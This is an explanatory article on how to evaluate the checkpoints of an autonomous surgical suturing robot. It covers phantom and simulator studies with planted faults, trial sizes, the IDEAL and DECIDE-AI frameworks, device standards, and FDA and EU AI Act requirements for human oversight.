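The software can then run silently during ordinary operations, with its prompts hidden from the team. *From scanner to scalpel*, a September 2026 article on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, distinguishes this silent evaluation from tests on old data and from live use. It also argues against judging maturity by the number of patients, because an algorithm trained on millions of past observations may still have no evidence from live clinical use. Silent running would give the first realistic estimate of how often the bowel moves more than 3 mm.

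Phantoms let researchers control how the tissue moves. A motor could shift the whole bowel, push its edge outward between two markers that stay still, turn one end about its axis, or pull the tissue away as the needle approaches. For each type of deformation, the researchers would include movements just below and just above the size that would cause harm, because large movements are easy to detect. They would measure the tissue's true position with an instrument the robot doesn't use, such as a contact probe.

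It takes 59 independent trials without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the trigger misses no more than 5% of one type of harmful deformation. STAR's phantom trial imposed 15 deformations, so even if the trigger had caught them all, its true miss rate could plausibly have been as high as 18%. False prompts are much easier to study, because a phantom that only imitates breathing can run unattended for hours.

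### Planted faults in a simulator

Researchers can use a simulator to test, without risk to patients, whether surgeons catch wrong plans. Surgeons who know that a study is about faulty plans will look for them, so the fault has to come as a surprise. With an ethics committee's approval, researchers could say that they are testing a new workflow and will explain the full purpose afterwards. Each surgeon would first supervise several joins with correct prompts and plans. Then one new plan would place a stitch off the edge of the bowel.

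The study should use several kinds of fault, given to different surgeons:

- A stitch site that is visibly off the bowel tests whether the surgeon looks.
- A depth error that is hard to see from the camera's direction tests whether the screen gives the surgeon enough information.
- A deformation that brings no prompt tests whether the surgeon is still watching, and how long it takes to stop the robot.
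- A failure with the needle halfway through the wall tests whether the surgeon can take over and finish.

A study that shows each surgeon only one unexpected fault needs many surgeons. If 12 of 40 surgeons approved the faulty plan, the true share could be from about 18% to 45%. To detect a drop in approvals from 30% to 15% with a better screen, researchers would need about 120 surgeons for each screen. Giving each surgeon ten faults would reduce that number, but after the second or third the surgeon would expect more, and the results would look better than those in a real operating room. A reasonable compromise is to analyse the first fault separately and use the later ones to compare types of fault.

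The simulator should also include the distractions of an operating room, such as alarms, questions about another patient and pressure to finish, because without them the surgeon has nothing to do except check the plan.

### Animals and first patients

Animal studies add bleeding, breathing and swelling to the test conditions. Researchers can also use them to find out how long the robot can safely wait. For example, they could hold a half-finished join under the planned tension for one, three or five minutes and then examine the tissue for tears and loss of blood supply.

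The robot's workflow should stay the same from the last phantom tests to the animal tests. STAR's workflow changed, so its phantom and pig results come from different ways of dividing the work between surgeon and robot. If the team has to change the threshold or the approval screen, it should repeat the simulator study, because surgeons may respond differently to the new version.

In the first patients, the robot could place a few stitches in the most accessible part of the join while the surgeon approved each one and sewed the rest by hand. Before the study starts, the team should state the conditions under which the robot may operate, its known failure modes and the person accountable for supervising it. *The robotic PIANO* calls for declaring all three for every automated function. An independent committee should review each operation and have the power to stop the study.

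Seeing no serious harm in the first few patients would be only mildly reassuring. If the robot caused serious harm in 10% of operations, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing none in the first ten patients. The main purpose of an early clinical study is to find problems that didn't appear in the laboratory and to check that the team can recover from them.

### Comparing three versions of the same robot

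Most trials of surgical robots compare a whole robot with another way of operating. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, list the difficulties: surgeons can't be blinded to the method, surgeons and patients have strong preferences, results depend on the surgeon's experience, and the technology may change before the trial ends. Like STAR's trials, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the checkpoint.

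A better comparison would use one robot with three software settings. The cameras, suturing tool, planning software and 3 mm trigger would be identical.

| Setting | What the robot does when the trigger fires | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Stops, proposes a new plan and waits | Approves or rejects the plan |
| Automatic replanning | Makes a new plan and continues | Watches, and can stop the robot |
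| Continuous monitoring | Continues with the old plan and shows the measured movement on the screen | Watches, and decides when to stop or ask for a new plan |

Comparing prompts with automatic replanning would show what the surgeon's approval adds. Comparing prompts with continuous monitoring, with the same measurements available to the surgeon in both cases, would show whether having the robot stop and ask helps.

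Researchers should run this comparison on phantoms first. The monitoring setting may never be acceptable in patients, because unless the surgeon intervened, the robot would carry on with a plan that its own trigger had rejected. A patient trial might therefore include only the settings that performed well enough in animals.

In a trial with patients, the surgeon would first practise with every setting until performance levelled off. A computer would then choose the setting at random for each operation. The surgeon would know which setting was in use, but the people judging the stitches on video would not need to know. The main measure would be the share of operations with an uncorrected stitch outside agreed limits. The trial would also measure leaks, takeovers, workload and time.

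The size of the trial depends on the question. Detecting a difference between error rates of 9% and 16% takes about 350 operations per setting. But a manufacturer that wanted to drop the approval step would have to show that automatic replanning was not meaningfully worse, and failing to find a difference in a small trial would not show that. If both settings had an error rate of 9% and the trial had to exclude an increase of more than 3 percentage points, it would need about 1,100 operations per setting.

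### IDEAL and DECIDE-AI

IDEAL is a framework for testing new surgical methods in stages, much as drug trials have phases. The letters stand for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024) adapted it to robots.

The adapted framework groups the stages into three periods. In stages 0 to 2a, laboratory work and the first patients are used to test whether the robot is safe and feasible. In stages 2b and 3, larger studies compare it with current practice. Stage 4 covers monitoring once many hospitals use the robot. According to Guzman and colleagues, the framework recommends examining a robot's AI components separately before testing them in simulators. In stage 2b, several hospitals follow patients together and agree on who a later randomised trial should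 include and what it should measure. For suturing robots, this would be the stage to define what counts as a false prompt or a missed deformation.

The framework considers the device, the clinician, the patient and the health system at each stage. *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024), a summary by the IDEAL Collaboration, which developed the framework, recommends that evaluators test claims that robots are easier on the surgeon, allow for the surgeon's learning curve, and consider who is accountable when a partly autonomous robot makes an error. It also argues that testing has to continue for robots that contain AI and gain autonomy, because one-off evaluation no longer works for them. *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems* adds that developers must document changes to the device during the early stages.

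Autonomous functions were still at the start of this testing process in 2022. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, a review whose search ended in May of that year, found 129 studies. All were at stage 0, and none involved patients. Only two described Level 3 autonomy.

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting early clinical studies, when AI that supports a clinician's decisions moves from the laboratory to its first patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and described it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones.

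DECIDE-AI treats the clinicians who use the software as study participants, so researchers should report how they chose and trained these clinicians. They should also report how often clinicians followed the software's advice, why they departed from it and whether it changed their minds. The report should list errors and their causes, whether in the software, the hardware or the user, and cover usability and learning curves.

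In a study of checkpoints, the rate at which surgeons agree with the robot is hard to interpret on its own. If surgeons approve 98% of new plans, the plans may be very good, or the surgeons may be approving almost any plan they see. The approval rate is informative only if someone independently judges which plans were faulty.

Vasey and colleagues consider trust important to how such systems perform, but they left it out because there is no accepted way to measure it. They kept human factors in the live study because even thorough laboratory tests can miss problems that arise in practice. A comparison group is optional, since early studies are usually too small to show a difference in effectiveness.

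DECIDE-AI sets standards for how studies are reported, not how they are conducted. A team that never measured learning curves can satisfy the item on learning curves by saying so and giving a reason. The guideline also concerns systems that support human decisions, so it fits the replanning prompt and approval screen better than the robot's autonomous needle driving.

### Risk, usability and robot standards

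ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, reduce the risks and verify that each safeguard works. Safer design comes first, then protective measures in the device, then warnings and training. A trigger that stops the robot is a protective measure, whereas an instruction to watch for bulging tissue counts only as a warning. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer has to set and justify its own.

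The usability standard IEC 62366-1 requires the manufacturer to identify how someone could make a harmful mistake with the device, improve the interface through repeated tests, and then evaluate the final version with representative users. Approving a plan with a misplaced stitch would be an obvious mistake to include.

Usability tests are good at finding confusing screens but don't reliably estimate how often rare errors occur. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each group of users for the final test. Even if all 15 surgeons in a test rejected a faulty plan, up to 18% of surgeons in general might approve it. A manufacturer that relies on surgeon approval as a safeguard therefore also needs a larger study in which surgeons review plans with deliberately planted faults.

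IEC 80601-2-77 adds to the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment and covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Essential performance means a clinical function whose loss, beyond limits set by the manufacturer, would create an unacceptable risk. If a suturing robot depends on its trigger to avoid misplaced stitches, the manufacturer has good reason to treat the trigger as essential performance and state how many deformations it may miss. The standard does not limit the share of wrong plans that surgeons may approve.

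### Requirements in the United States

Guzman and colleagues describe the FDA's three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices substantially equivalent to an existing one, De Novo classification for new devices of low to moderate risk, and premarket approval for high-risk devices. They report that premarket approval is rare for surgical AI. If a robot poses a significant risk to patients, the manufacturer also needs the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption, to test it in a clinical study before it reaches the market.

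Guzman and colleagues propose stricter rules for systems that can start an irreversible action by themselves, which would include a robot that drives a needle. Such systems would go through De Novo classification or premarket approval, with clinical trials in several phases, an analysis of failures, compulsory registries and automatic shutdown triggers. These rules are not current law, and the proposal does not set a minimum number of procedures, which its table of requirements lists as "X".

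A software update that changes the threshold also changes how often surgeons see prompts. Manufacturers of AI devices can agree on some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the permitted changes, sets out the tests and acceptance criteria, and assesses the benefits and risks. If a manufacturer wanted to use such a plan to lower the threshold from 3 to 2.5 mm, the tests should cover surgeons' responses as well as the trigger's accuracy, because extra false prompts could cancel the benefit.

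### Requirements in the European Union

Medical devices in the European Union must meet the Medical Device Regulation. The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that an outside body has to assess. Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee these systems while they are in use.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, to interpret its output and disregard or reverse it, and to stop the system safely. The article also requires that the system let them remain aware of automation bias.

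These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, the date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set for AI in products covered by Annex I of the Act. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the previous date as 2 August 2027 and explains that lawmakers rejected a proposal to move medical devices to a part of the annex with lighter duties, and moved only machinery there.

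Under the 2026 regulation, the European Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplication. In general, a robot on the market before August 2028 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

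Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how many wrong plans a surgeon may approve before oversight stops being effective. A manufacturer could try to comply by adding a stop button and warning surgeons about automation bias, but a surgeon who knows about the bias may still approve a faulty plan. A study that deliberately includes faulty plans would be much stronger evidence, because it would measure how often surgeons using the manufacturer's approval screen reject them.
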